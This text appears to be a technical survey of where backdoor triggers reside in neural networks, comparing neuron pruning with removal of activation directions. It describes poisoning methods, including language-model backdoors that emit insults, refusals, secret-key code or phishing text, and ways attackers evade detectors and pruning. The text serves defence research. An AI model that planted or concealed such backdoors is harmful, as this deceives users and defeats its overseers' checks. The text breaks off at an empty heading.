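# Are Backdoor Triggers Located in Neurons or in Activation Directions?

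## Backdoors, neurons and directions: the background

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs. To repair such a network, one has to find where inside it the trigger takes effect, and published experimental results on this question seem to contradict each other.

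WaNet is an attack on image classifiers whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) tested their poisoned networks against a defence that deletes the neurons that are least active on ordinary images, on the assumption that these contain the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images was never clearly higher than the attack's success rate, no matter how many neurons they deleted, so removing the backdoor also ruined the classifier. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) took classifiers with the same kind of warp trigger, computed a single direction in their internal activations, and edited the weights so that the layers could no longer output anything along that direction. In one network, trained on Tiny ImageNet with a tenth of the images poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.7%, while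 accuracy on ordinary images fell from 62.7% to 61.6%. Over 33 networks and several kinds of trigger, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%.

The two experiments are not a controlled comparison. Nguyen and Tran attacked convolutional networks, whereas the 2026 networks are transformers. The 2026 team also used a trigger they already knew to find the direction, so they do not offer their edit as a practical defence. Still, the architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because in *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), pruning the first layer of a backdoored vision transformer hurt its ordinary performance faster than it weakened the backdoor.

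### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights until its answers agree with the labels on its training images, so anyone who supplies some of those images can teach it an extra rule. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner, gave the copies false labels, and added them to the training set. The digit's shape alone does not explain the false label, so the network learns to use the bright pixels. In one version, the false label was always the next digit up. That network gave the false label on more than 99% of images with the added pixels. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images, so testing it on ordinary digits would not have revealed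 the backdoor.

The same method worked on photographs of American street signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The trigger detector in a backdoored network has to share layers and weights with the ordinary classifier, because the user fixes the architecture in advance. Gu and colleagues picture two networks side by side, one classifying the sign and one detecting the trigger, with a switch between them, but an attacker cannot build that. How much the detector and the classifier overlap has to be measured. In the street-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when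 the trigger was present, which is close to what a separate detector would look like.

Two numbers recur in nearly every experiment. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. For a classifier, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

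Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the trained classifier, T adds the trigger to an image x, y is the true label and t is the attacker's target label. The condition y ≠ t matters. Without it, a perfectly honest classifier with ten equally common classes would score about 10%, simply by recognising the images that do belong to the target class.

A model can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered inputs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore also report robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class. After the direction edit described above, average robust accuracy was 64.7%, while clean accuracy was 82.0%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of that gap to the trigger itself, which distorts the image.

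### The attacks that recur

Five kinds of trigger come up again and again in work on where backdoors sit.

- BadNets uses a patch: the same small pattern in the same place on every poisoned image.
- Blended mixes a fixed picture faintly into the whole image. It goes back to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, who needed only about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 to push success above 90% on a face recognition system.
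- WaNet bends the image along a smooth warping field and adds nothing to it. When Nguyen and Tran asked 40 people to sort real images from warped ones, 28% of the answers were wrong. No earlier trigger in the same test got past 7.7%.
- Input-aware triggers differ for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network to draw a pattern for each picture, and they train the classifier to ignore a pattern that belongs to some other picture. On such mismatched pairs it still gave the correct label 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset.
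- In language models the trigger is a token, a phrase or some other fixed string in the prompt.

In a language model, the attacker wants the trigger to produce a chosen piece of text. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, trained models to answer triggered prompts with a fixed insult, a stock refusal, or code containing a secret key. The success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted response. The planted behaviour can also be harmless, which is convenient for research. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed trigger sequences make language models continue English prompts in French or German.

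These attacks differ in how much control the attacker needs. Wu and colleagues class BadNets and Blended as data poisoning, since the attacker only needs to add examples to the training set. WaNet and the input-aware attack require control of training itself. WaNet needs it because networks trained on warped images in the ordinary way learned to respond to pixel-level artefacts left by the warping, and an existing detector flagged these networks. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by also training on randomly perturbed warps with correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would trigger the backdoor. An attacker who controls training can influence what the network learns internally as well as what it outputs.

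Backdoor attacks also differ in how the poisoned examples are labeled. In a dirty-label attack, they carry the attacker's target label regardless of what they show, so a picture of a dog with a patch in the corner might be labeled as a bird. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a person. Inspecting the training data can expose dirty labels. Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, ranked the whole set by how badly a small trusted classifier did on each image, and found about 20 of the poisoned images among the worst 300.

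However, putting the trigger on correctly labelled birds does not work well, because the network can already recognise a bird without learning the patch. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class's images this way, only one class out of ten passed 50% success. They then made the poisoned birds slightly harder to recognise, either by blending them towards another class with an image generator or by adding small adversarial perturbations, so that the patch became the easier clue. Even so, clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than dirty-label attacks, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Karayalçin and colleagues studied only dirty-label attacks, so their result about single directions may not apply to clean-label ones.

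### Neurons and directions

When an input passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. In a simple network the vector at layer i is

aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and biases and φ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry in that list. In a convolutional network, where the same filter slides over the whole image, a whole channel (the output of one filter) counts as one neuron.

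The possible activation vectors of a layer form a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a vector of length one. We measure how far an activation vector a extends along a direction v by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of v and adding up the results. A direction is therefore a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

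Transformers add a complication. They keep a running vector, the residual stream, for each token of text or each patch of an image. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it twice, first from its attention component, which moves information between positions, and then from its MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

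All components share the residual stream, so information about the trigger can enter at one layer and stay available to later ones. That information need not line up with individual coordinates, especially if the model stores more features than it has neurons (superposition).

Pruning sets chosen neurons to zero or deletes them. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a property such as "the trigger is present" from the activations. Projection subtracts from an activation vector a its component along a chosen direction, given by a unit vector v, which leaves a − (v·a)v.

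A two-neuron example shows how pruning and projection can have different effects. In a plot with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical, ordinary cat pictures land at (4, 2) and ordinary dog pictures at (2, 4). The next layer subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 and outputs "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. It also adds the two neurons, and if the sum exceeds 7 it outputs the attacker's chosen label instead. Ordinary pictures have a sum of 6, so they are classified normally. The trigger adds 6 to each neuron, which puts triggered cats at (10, 8) and triggered dogs at (8, 10), both with a sum of 18. It moves every point in the same direction, roughly (0.71, 0.71), which is at 45 degrees to both axes.

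Pruning neuron 1 moves the triggered pictures to (0, 8) and (0, 10). Their sums still exceed 7, so the backdoor still fires. The ordinary pictures move to (0, 2) and (0, 4), where both differences are negative, so the network classifies every animal as a dog. Pruning neuron 2 also leaves the backdoor working, but the network then classifies every animal as a cat. Projecting out the diagonal moves all cats, triggered or not, to (1, −1) and all dogs to (−1, 1). The sums are then zero, so the backdoor no longer fires, and the differences still distinguish cats from dogs.

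The example is constructed so that nothing necessary for classification lies along the diagonal, which may not be true of a real network. But it does show that a backdoor can involve every neuron in a layer and still occupy only one direction in activation space.

In a layer with hundreds or thousands of neurons, a trigger might change only a handful of them. It might instead change many neurons in fixed proportions, as in the drawing, so that its effect is spread across neurons but lies along one direction or a few. Or it might shift the activations of different inputs in many unrelated directions, each involving many neurons, so that no short list of neurons or directions would capture its effect. Input-aware triggers seem like natural candidates for this last case, although trigger patterns that look different can still shift the network's activations in the same way.

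### Why the location matters

Where the backdoor sits determines which repairs are possible and how much accuracy they sacrifice. If a few neurons carry it and do little else, a defender can delete them with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and removes the neurons that stay inactive. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used this method to cut the success rate of a backdoor in a speech recogniser from 77% to 13%, while clean accuracy fell by about 4%. They then acted as the attacker and trained a second recogniser with the same task and trigger, changing only the backdoor's location so that clean and triggered inputs used the same neurons. Reducing the attack's success rate to 13% again now lowered clean accuracy by 55%.

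If the trigger's effect lies along one direction, editing the weights can remove it while leaving the neurons in place. Kim and colleagues did this in most layers of two small language models, Gemma and Qwen, and the trigger's average success rate fell from about 99% to 1.67% and 5%. The models lost less than 1% of their performance on standard tests.

Repairs that ignore the backdoor's location have to change the model more broadly. In the same experiments, further training on clean examples left the attacks with average success rates of 69% and 65%, with large differences between attacks. A stronger method, which retrains the model with a penalty meant to suppress backdoors, lowered the rate for Gemma to 5% but reduced the model's measured ability by nearly 15%. The last resort is training from scratch on trusted data. Even for AlexNet, an image network that was already old in 2018, Liu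 and colleagues put the training time at more than six days, compared with under an hour for fine-tuning.

Removing a single direction can also have side effects. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor directions in their models overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one Gemma model, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit reduced the increase to about 6 points.

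## Two ways to measure how concentrated a backdoor is

Two numbers, a count of neurons and a count of directions, are enough to make the descriptions "a few neurons" and "one direction" precise. Both come from the same set of measurements.

### The matrix of trigger differences

We run each of n inputs through the network twice, once without the trigger and once with it. At a chosen layer of d neurons, we subtract the first activation vector from the second to get the trigger difference for that input, a list of d numbers. Stacking these lists as rows gives an n × d matrix D. Entry Dᵢⱼ is how much the trigger changes the activation of neuron j on input i.

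Each D describes one layer, and the choice of layer matters. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, averaged the trigger differences of 100 images at five depths in backdoored image classifiers. They then subtracted that average from the activations of triggered images and checked how many the classifier labelled correctly. In one network with a WaNet trigger, the classifier labelled 7% correctly when they subtracted the average after the first block of layers, and 90% when they subtracted it after the second. With an input-aware trigger, the figures were 22% after the third block and 88% after the fourth. The same trigger can apparently be close to a single shared shift at one layer and far from it one block earlier.

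D should not be mean-centred, because subtracting each column's average can remove the backdoor's effect from the data. Centring is a common and usually harmless first step in measuring the dimensionality of activations. But if the trigger adds exactly the same vector to every input, all the rows of D are identical, and centring turns D into a matrix of zeros. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), which compares ways of finding directions that change a model's behaviour, covers this case. Averaging identical differences recovers the vector exactly, whereas principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variance, cannot recover it because the differences do not vary.

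Some researchers centre the matrix anyway. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that modify a language model through a few internal channels (eight per module in their case) while the original weights stay frozen. They stacked 72 trigger differences per module, centred the matrix, and still found directions whose removal stopped the backdoor in most of their models. A likely reason is that the trigger's strength varied. Suppose the trigger shifts half the inputs by 8 and the other half by 12 along one direction. Subtracting the average shift of 10 leaves −2 and +2 along the same direction, but the average squared size drops from 104 to 4. A centred matrix can therefore still reveal the direction while badly understating how much of the trigger's effect that direction accounts for.

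### Counting neurons

The energy of neuron j is the sum of the squared entries in its column:

cⱼ = D₁ⱼ² + D₂ⱼ² + … + Dₙⱼ².

The participation ratio turns these energies into a count of neurons:

participation ratio = (Σ cⱼ)² / Σ cⱼ².

If k neurons have equal energy e and the rest have none, this ratio equals (ke)² / (ke²) = k. Physicists use the same formula to count the lattice sites a quantum particle occupies. In *Localization in tight-binding models with power-law distributed couplings* (2026), for example, it equals 1 for a particle on a single site and N for a particle with equal amplitude on all N sites.

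The participation ratio gives small changes little weight. This matters because a trigger usually changes nearly all the neurons a little, so counting every neuron that changes would be useless. If one neuron has energy 100 and 99 others have energy 1 each, the ratio is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar measure for convolutional channels, trigger-activated change (TAC). TAC is closely related to cⱼ, but it averages the sizes of the changes instead of adding their squares.

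In machine learning, the participation ratio more often counts directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), like many other papers, applies it to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. The same formula can give completely different answers for columns and for eigenvalues, so a reported "participation ratio" means little unless the reader knows which were used.

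### Counting directions

For any direction v, the energy along v is the sum over all inputs of (v·row)², the squared component of each trigger difference along v. Some direction makes this sum as large as possible. The maximum is σ₁², the square of D's largest singular value. The stable rank compares the total energy with it:

stable rank = Σ cⱼ / σ₁².

The stable rank is therefore the reciprocal of the share of energy that the best single direction captures. If one direction holds all the energy, the stable rank is 1. If the best direction holds a quarter, it is 4. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that the stable rank of any non-zero matrix lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values. The two are equal when all the non-zero singular values are equal. But if each singular value is half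 the one before, a matrix can have a rank in the thousands and a stable rank below 4/3.

Fu and Gao report the share of energy in the top direction for several adapters. In one with three triggers and three different malicious responses, the share averaged 0.58 across modules, or a stable rank of about 1.7. In another, where one trigger produced a shell command and the other a phishing paragraph in Chinese, the share was 0.81, or a stable rank of about 1.2. These numbers, which come from centred matrices, are less impressive than they look because an adapter with eight channels cannot produce trigger differences of rank above 8.

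Stable rank does not show how a backdoor's energy is spread below the top direction. A stable rank of 2 fits a backdoor split equally between two directions, but also one with half its energy on one direction and the other half scattered over 99 more. Removing the top two directions would eliminate the first backdoor but leave almost half the energy of the second. For this reason, *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), a study of how network activations change over time, also reports effective rank. This measure is more sensitive to a long tail because it uses the entropy of all the singular values, though plotting the values themselves is better still.

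### Four cases in a layer of 100 neurons

| How the trigger acts | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| It changes one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| It changes all 100 neurons by the same amount, on every input | 100 | 1 |
| It changes five neurons, each on a different fifth of the inputs | 5 | 5 |
| It moves each input in a random direction, with no direction favoured | near 100 | near 100, with many inputs |

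The second row shows a dense direction. Every column of the matrix has the same energy, so the neuron count is 100. But every row of the matrix is the same vector, so one direction captures all the energy.

In the third row, each input activates exactly one of the five neurons, so each trigger difference points along one of five perpendicular axes. The energy is split equally among these axes, and no direction captures more than a fifth of it. If all five neurons had changed together by equal amounts, the participation ratio would still be 5, but the stable rank would be 1.

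The last row describes a truly spread-out backdoor, which can look more concentrated than it is when there are few inputs. In a limited number of random vectors, some direction always captures more than an equal share by chance. If the entries of D are independent and normally distributed, random matrix theory puts the stable rank at roughly d / (1 + √(d/n))². For d = 100, this gives about 25 with 100 inputs, 58 with 1,000 and 83 with 10,000. The participation ratio of the columns does not have this problem and is already about 98 with 100 inputs.

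Chun and colleagues found a related bias in the participation ratio of eigenvalues. Under their assumptions, the reciprocal of the estimate is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of sampled neurons and γ the true dimensionality, so a small sample of inputs or neurons always lowers the estimate. They derive a correction for this measure. For the stable rank, the simplest safeguard is to compare it with that of a random matrix of the same shape. With 72 inputs and 100 neurons, pure noise has a stable rank of about 21, so a measured value of 20 would not be evidence of a low-rank backdoor.

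Noise can also make centring misleading. Suppose a trigger shifts every input by 10 along one direction and adds independent noise of variance 1 to each of 100 neurons. The average energy per input is 100 from the shift and 100 from the noise. The shift's direction captures 101 of the 200, so with many inputs the stable rank is just under 2. Centring removes the shift and leaves the noise, which raises the stable rank to nearly 100. A nearly one-dimensional backdoor would then be classified as spread across many directions.

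### Few neurons imply few directions, but not the reverse

If the trigger changes only k neurons, D has only k non-zero columns, so its rank is at most k. A backdoor confined to a few neurons is therefore also confined to a few directions. The converse does not hold, because a single direction can involve many neurons, as the dense direction in the table does.

The same holds for the two soft counts: the stable rank can never exceed the participation ratio. The neuron axes are themselves directions, so the best direction captures at least as much energy as the most affected neuron:

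σ₁² ≥ max cⱼ.

So the stable rank is at most Σ cⱼ / max cⱼ. The participation ratio is at least Σ cⱼ / max cⱼ, because Σ cⱼ² ≤ max cⱼ · Σ cⱼ. The stable rank therefore cannot exceed the participation ratio, so a backdoor cannot have few neurons and many directions. This leaves only the three arrangements described in the previous section.

The two counts also differ in that rotating the axes used to describe the activations can change the participation ratio but not the stable rank. Each trigger difference keeps its length and its angle to every other difference, so the singular values of D and the stable rank stay the same. The participation ratio can change because each column now holds a different mixture of the old neurons. In the two-neuron drawing from the previous section, the trigger added 6 to each neuron, which gives a participation ratio of 2 and a stable rank of 1. If we rotate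 the axes by 45 degrees, the same shift lies entirely on one axis, so both counts are 1. The first two rows of the table also show the same backdoor described with different axes.

In some parts of a network, the choice of axes is close to arbitrary. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on a theorem that rotating the activations passed between a transformer's blocks and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. (Networks with standard layer normalisation need some care, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because that operation subtracts the mean across neurons and so singles out one direction.) An engineer could therefore use a rotation to reduce a backdoor's participation ratio in the residual stream from 100 to 1 without changing the output. This is impossible inside an MLP because the non-linear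 function acts on each neuron separately, so a count of neurons is easier to interpret there.

Rotating a component's output without adjusting the rest of the network does change behaviour. Fu and Gao tried this on a clean adapter that had some resistance to poisoning. After two passes over five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 41.7% of the time. They then rotated the adapter's outputs at random, which preserved all 1,344 singular values almost perfectly, and the same poisoning made the attack succeed every time. Singular values measure how concentrated a change is, but its effect also depends on its direction.

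### What a repair costs

Suppose a defender wants to remove a backdoor whose trigger adds 1 to each of 100 neurons. This shifts the activation vector a by a length of √100 = 10 in the direction v = (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1). The next layer computes v·a, a tenth of the sum of the activations, and outputs the attacker's label if the result is 5 or more. On ordinary inputs, each neuron varies independently around zero with variance 1, so the total clean variance is 100 and v·a stays close to zero. The trigger raises v·a by 10.

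Each deleted neuron reduces that rise by 0.1. After 50 deletions the rise is exactly 5, which is still enough to fire the backdoor, so the defender has to delete a 51st neuron. Deleting all 51 destroys 51% of the clean variance. Projecting out v removes the entire shift, along with the ordinary variation along v. That variation has variance 1, so the projection destroys 1% of the clean variance.

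Even 51 deletions would stop the backdoor only on an average input. The average rise would then be 4.9, but if the activations are normally distributed, ordinary variation among the surviving neurons would still push about 44% of triggered inputs over the threshold. Bringing the success rate below 1% takes 64 deletions. The number of deletions needed also depends on the attacker's safety margin. Bringing the average rise below the threshold takes 11 deletions if the threshold is 9, and 81 if it is 2. The loss from the projection is 1% in every case.

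Pruning is a projection that can only remove neuron axes. If the trigger moved a single neuron by 10, pruning that neuron and projecting out the trigger direction would be the same operation and would cause the same 1% loss. For the five neurons that fire on different inputs, both methods have to remove five dimensions. Projection has an advantage only when the participation ratio is well above the stable rank.

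The example depends on three idealizations, and they do not all matter equally.

The number of neurons to prune depends on a linear readout, in which the next layer adds up activations along v. The final layer of a classifier has such a readout, but other layers may not. Projecting out v can work even without one. If the trigger only ever adds multiples of v, the projection makes the triggered and clean activation vectors identical, so everything computed from that layer onwards is identical too, even if the computation is non-linear. With real, noisy trigger differences, some of the shift survives the projection and could still affect a non-linear layer.

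If the shift is spread unevenly, the defender can start by deleting the neurons that carry the most of it. Suppose ten neurons move by 3 and the other ninety by a third. The shift still has length 10, but the participation ratio is about 12. Each of the ten neurons that move most contributes 0.9 to the rise, so deleting six of them is enough when the threshold is 5. In general, when the readout points along the shift, each neuron's contribution to the rise is proportional to its energy cⱼ. If the threshold is half the rise, the defender needs to delete only the smallest group of neurons that holds more than half the energy.

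The assumption most likely to fail is that clean activity is equal and uncorrelated across neurons, and the 1% figure depends directly on it. If every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1 on ordinary inputs, the clean variance along v would be 10.9, and the projection would remove about 11% of the total clean variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it would remove just over half. Pruning 51 neurons would still remove 51%, but the remaining neurons would duplicate much of what the deleted ones carried, so pruning might well do less harm than projection.

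The error can also go the other way. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical analysis of poisoned training, finds in a simplified setting that the trained model is most sensitive to triggers along directions where the data vary least. Removing such a direction would remove less than 1% of the variance. However, variance only roughly indicates how useful a direction is. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the direction tied to a language model's own prediction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation and carries little of the variance. Deleting it would seem nearly harmless by this measure but could wreck the output.

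The example also assumes that ordinary activations average zero along v. If they don't, projection removes that average too, which shifts the activations of every clean input. Ahlers and colleagues tried a version that resets the component along the trigger direction to its clean average. It recovered more correct labels than subtracting the estimated shift for BadNets and Blended, but could do worse for WaNet and input-aware triggers.

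Fu and Gao's adapters allow a small-scale comparison with real backdoors, with the eight internal channels taking the place of neurons. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the backdoor fired on 60.4% of 240 test prompts that ended in various suffixes. Projecting out one direction per module reduced this rate to 0.0%. Pruning one channel per module reduced it to 49.2% when they chose the least active channel and 28.7% when they chose the one most sensitive to the trigger. But pruning the two most sensitive channels also reduced it to 0.0%, and changed the weights less than the projection did. A modest gap is expected because, with only eight channels, a backdoor cannot be much more spread out over channels than over directions.

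In these adapters, the loss from projection was sometimes well above the idealized 1%. The main trigger direction overlapped heavily with the main direction of clean activity, with an average squared cosine of 0.55 (0 means perpendicular, 1 means parallel). In an adapter trained to give every answer a fixed format, projection reduced correctly formatted answers from 100% to 86%, while pruning four channels kept them at 94%. That comparison used only 50 prompts, and the difference between the two repairs was not statistically significant.

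The single projection failed on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B. The backdoor's success rate on the varied suffixes fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%, and the exact trigger used in training still worked every time. To stop the backdoor, Fu and Gao had to shrink the adapter's output weights to 30% of their original size across all eight channels. They conclude that this backdoor was spread redundantly over the channels, although they did not report its stable rank. In the other six model configurations they tested, removing one direction per module was enough.

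## Why a trigger may not line up with individual neurons

In the last section's worked example, the trigger moved all 100 neurons because we built the example that way. In a real network, which neurons the trigger moves depends on training. According to the superposition hypothesis, the best-known theory of how training assigns features to neurons, networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or a trigger patch.

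The hypothesis relies on the fact that a space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m.

### The toy model and its loss

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

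h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x lists the feature values, h is the hidden activation vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights each feature's squared error by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

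With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The cost of this packing is interference. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the network should read zero for feature j, but it reads Wⱼ·Wᵢ. In the pentagon, with directions of length one, an active feature raises the reading of each neighbour by about 0.31 and lowers the other two to about −0.81. For a network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

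Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as they overlap. In this linear case, the network never achieves a lower loss by storing more than m features. The ReLU changes that because it turns the −0.81 into zero, which adds nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias b can remove small positive readings too. Interference then causes most of its error when several features are active together, which rarely happens if they are sparse.

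Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved bounds on how many features can be active together if the network has to recover exactly which ones are on, treating each feature as either on or off. With d neurons, n features and well-spread directions, recovery works with high probability for randomly chosen sets of up to the order of d/log n active features. If it has to work for every possible set, the guarantee shrinks to the order of √(d/log n) for random directions, or √d for the most evenly spaced ones. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 720 active features for randomly chosen sets, against 27 or 100 in the worst case. The worst case is the relevant one for security because an attacker can choose unusual combinations of features. The theorems show what a good set of directions can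 do, but they don't show that training will find one.

### What the theory predicts for a trigger

A trigger is rare in the training data, which favours sharing a dimension with other features, but it strongly affects the loss on the images that contain it, which favours a dimension of its own. We have to infer from the toy model which effect is stronger, but we can make rough numerical estimates.

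Elhage and colleagues analysed the smallest case, two features and one hidden dimension. The network can store only the first feature, store only the second, or store both in opposite directions, in which case it makes errors only when both are present. Suppose the first is a clean feature with importance 1, present in a share p of inputs, and the second is a trigger with importance I, present independently in a share q. With the biases at zero, sharing gives an average loss of pq(1 + I)/6. Giving the dimension to the trigger alone sacrifices the clean feature, at a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is therefore cheaper as long as

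I < (2 − 1.5p)/q − 1.

If the clean feature appears in 10% of inputs and the trigger in 1%, the trigger would have to be more than 184 times as important as the clean feature to occupy the dimension alone. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% lowers this threshold to 17.5 times. So in this model, the trigger's rarity strongly favors sharing the dimension, and heavier poisoning weakens that effect.

It is hard to say what the importance weight *I* would be in a real classifier, which does not train on reconstruction error. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) at least shows that a rare trigger can have a strong effect on training. It describes 100,000 models trained on random halves of a dataset in which 1% of images had a red square added. The number of poisoned examples a model had trained on affected its output on images with the square, but not on clean images.

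A feature may also move gradually from shared to dedicated storage. In the toy setting of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), a common feature jumps from being ignored to having its own dimension as its importance rises, while a sparse feature goes smoothly through partial sharing. If triggers behave like other sparse features, many should end up partly shared. An attacker who controls training can override this tendency, as Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg did when they trained a speech recogniser to use the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs.

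There seems to be no published direct test, in which someone plants a trigger in a toy model of superposition and checks where it ends up. The nearest theory comes from Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, who solved a model with a single non-linear neuron:

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c.

On clean data the best value of β is zero, so the neuron has no effect. Poisoning the data makes β negative, in proportion to the overlap between u and the trigger v, and inputs with a large component along u get the attacker's label. If the within-class variance along u is held fixed, the overlap is greatest when u is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the within-class covariance of the inputs. When input coordinates are correlated, this direction can have many nonzero coordinates even if the trigger changes only one. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap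 with the trigger stayed between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

Their model also explains why a backdoor can work even when few samples are poisoned. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many samples needs a trigger about three times as strong with this neuron, and ten times as strong with a purely linear classifier. But the clean task does not use the neuron, so the model cannot show whether a trigger would share neurons with other features in a network that has many of them.

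Sparse autoencoders offer a way to study this in full-sized networks. They are trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) proposes using one to look for trojan features. It hypothesises that a trigger should substantially change which dictionary features are active in a poisoned model but not in a clean one. Confirming this would show that the trigger has a recognisable direction, but learning which neurons that direction uses would still require looking at its weights.

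### When the neuron axes are special

In the toy model above, it makes no sense to ask whether a feature has its own neuron, because rotating the hidden space doesn't change the network's output. A rotation O replaces W with OW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. A feature that lies along one axis before the rotation can be spread across all of them afterwards. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its axes different from other directions.

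An activation function that acts on each neuron separately can make features line up with neurons. Applying a ReLU and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then applying the ReLU, so the next layer can no longer simply undo the rotation. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, features began to line up with neurons. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, and kept the best of 1,000 trained models at each sparsity level. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron stored one feature. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, three features each had their own neuron and three more shared the remaining two. At 4% or less, each feature used a pair of neurons.

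Even in that last case, no feature spread over the whole layer. Superposition in a ReLU layer can therefore mean that a trigger uses a small set of shared neurons rather than a dense direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model is a limited guide, because the hidden ReLU doesn't help with its task and the network bypasses it when possible.

Unlike convolutional channels and the neurons inside a transformer's MLP, the residual stream has no such activation functions, so the architecture gives no reason to expect a trigger to line up with one residual coordinate.

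The choice of axes can still matter in training because Adam, the optimiser used for most transformers, scales each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows this on a small matrix-fitting task. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs at the start made no difference to the matrix that Adam learned, but a general rotation changed it by about a third of its size. With plain gradient descent, neither change made a difference beyond rounding error.

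In transformers, a few residual coordinates take on extremely large values. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces these outliers to optimisers that keep running averages of the gradients, as Adam does. A modified optimiser that computes the averages in rotated coordinates almost eliminated them. *S2D* (2026) reviews evidence that rotating the basis also removes the outliers with no loss of performance, so the model does not seem to need them. These results show that trained residual coordinates are not fully interchangeable, but not that a particular feature, such as a trigger, will line up with one of them.

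### Random directions and rotated layers

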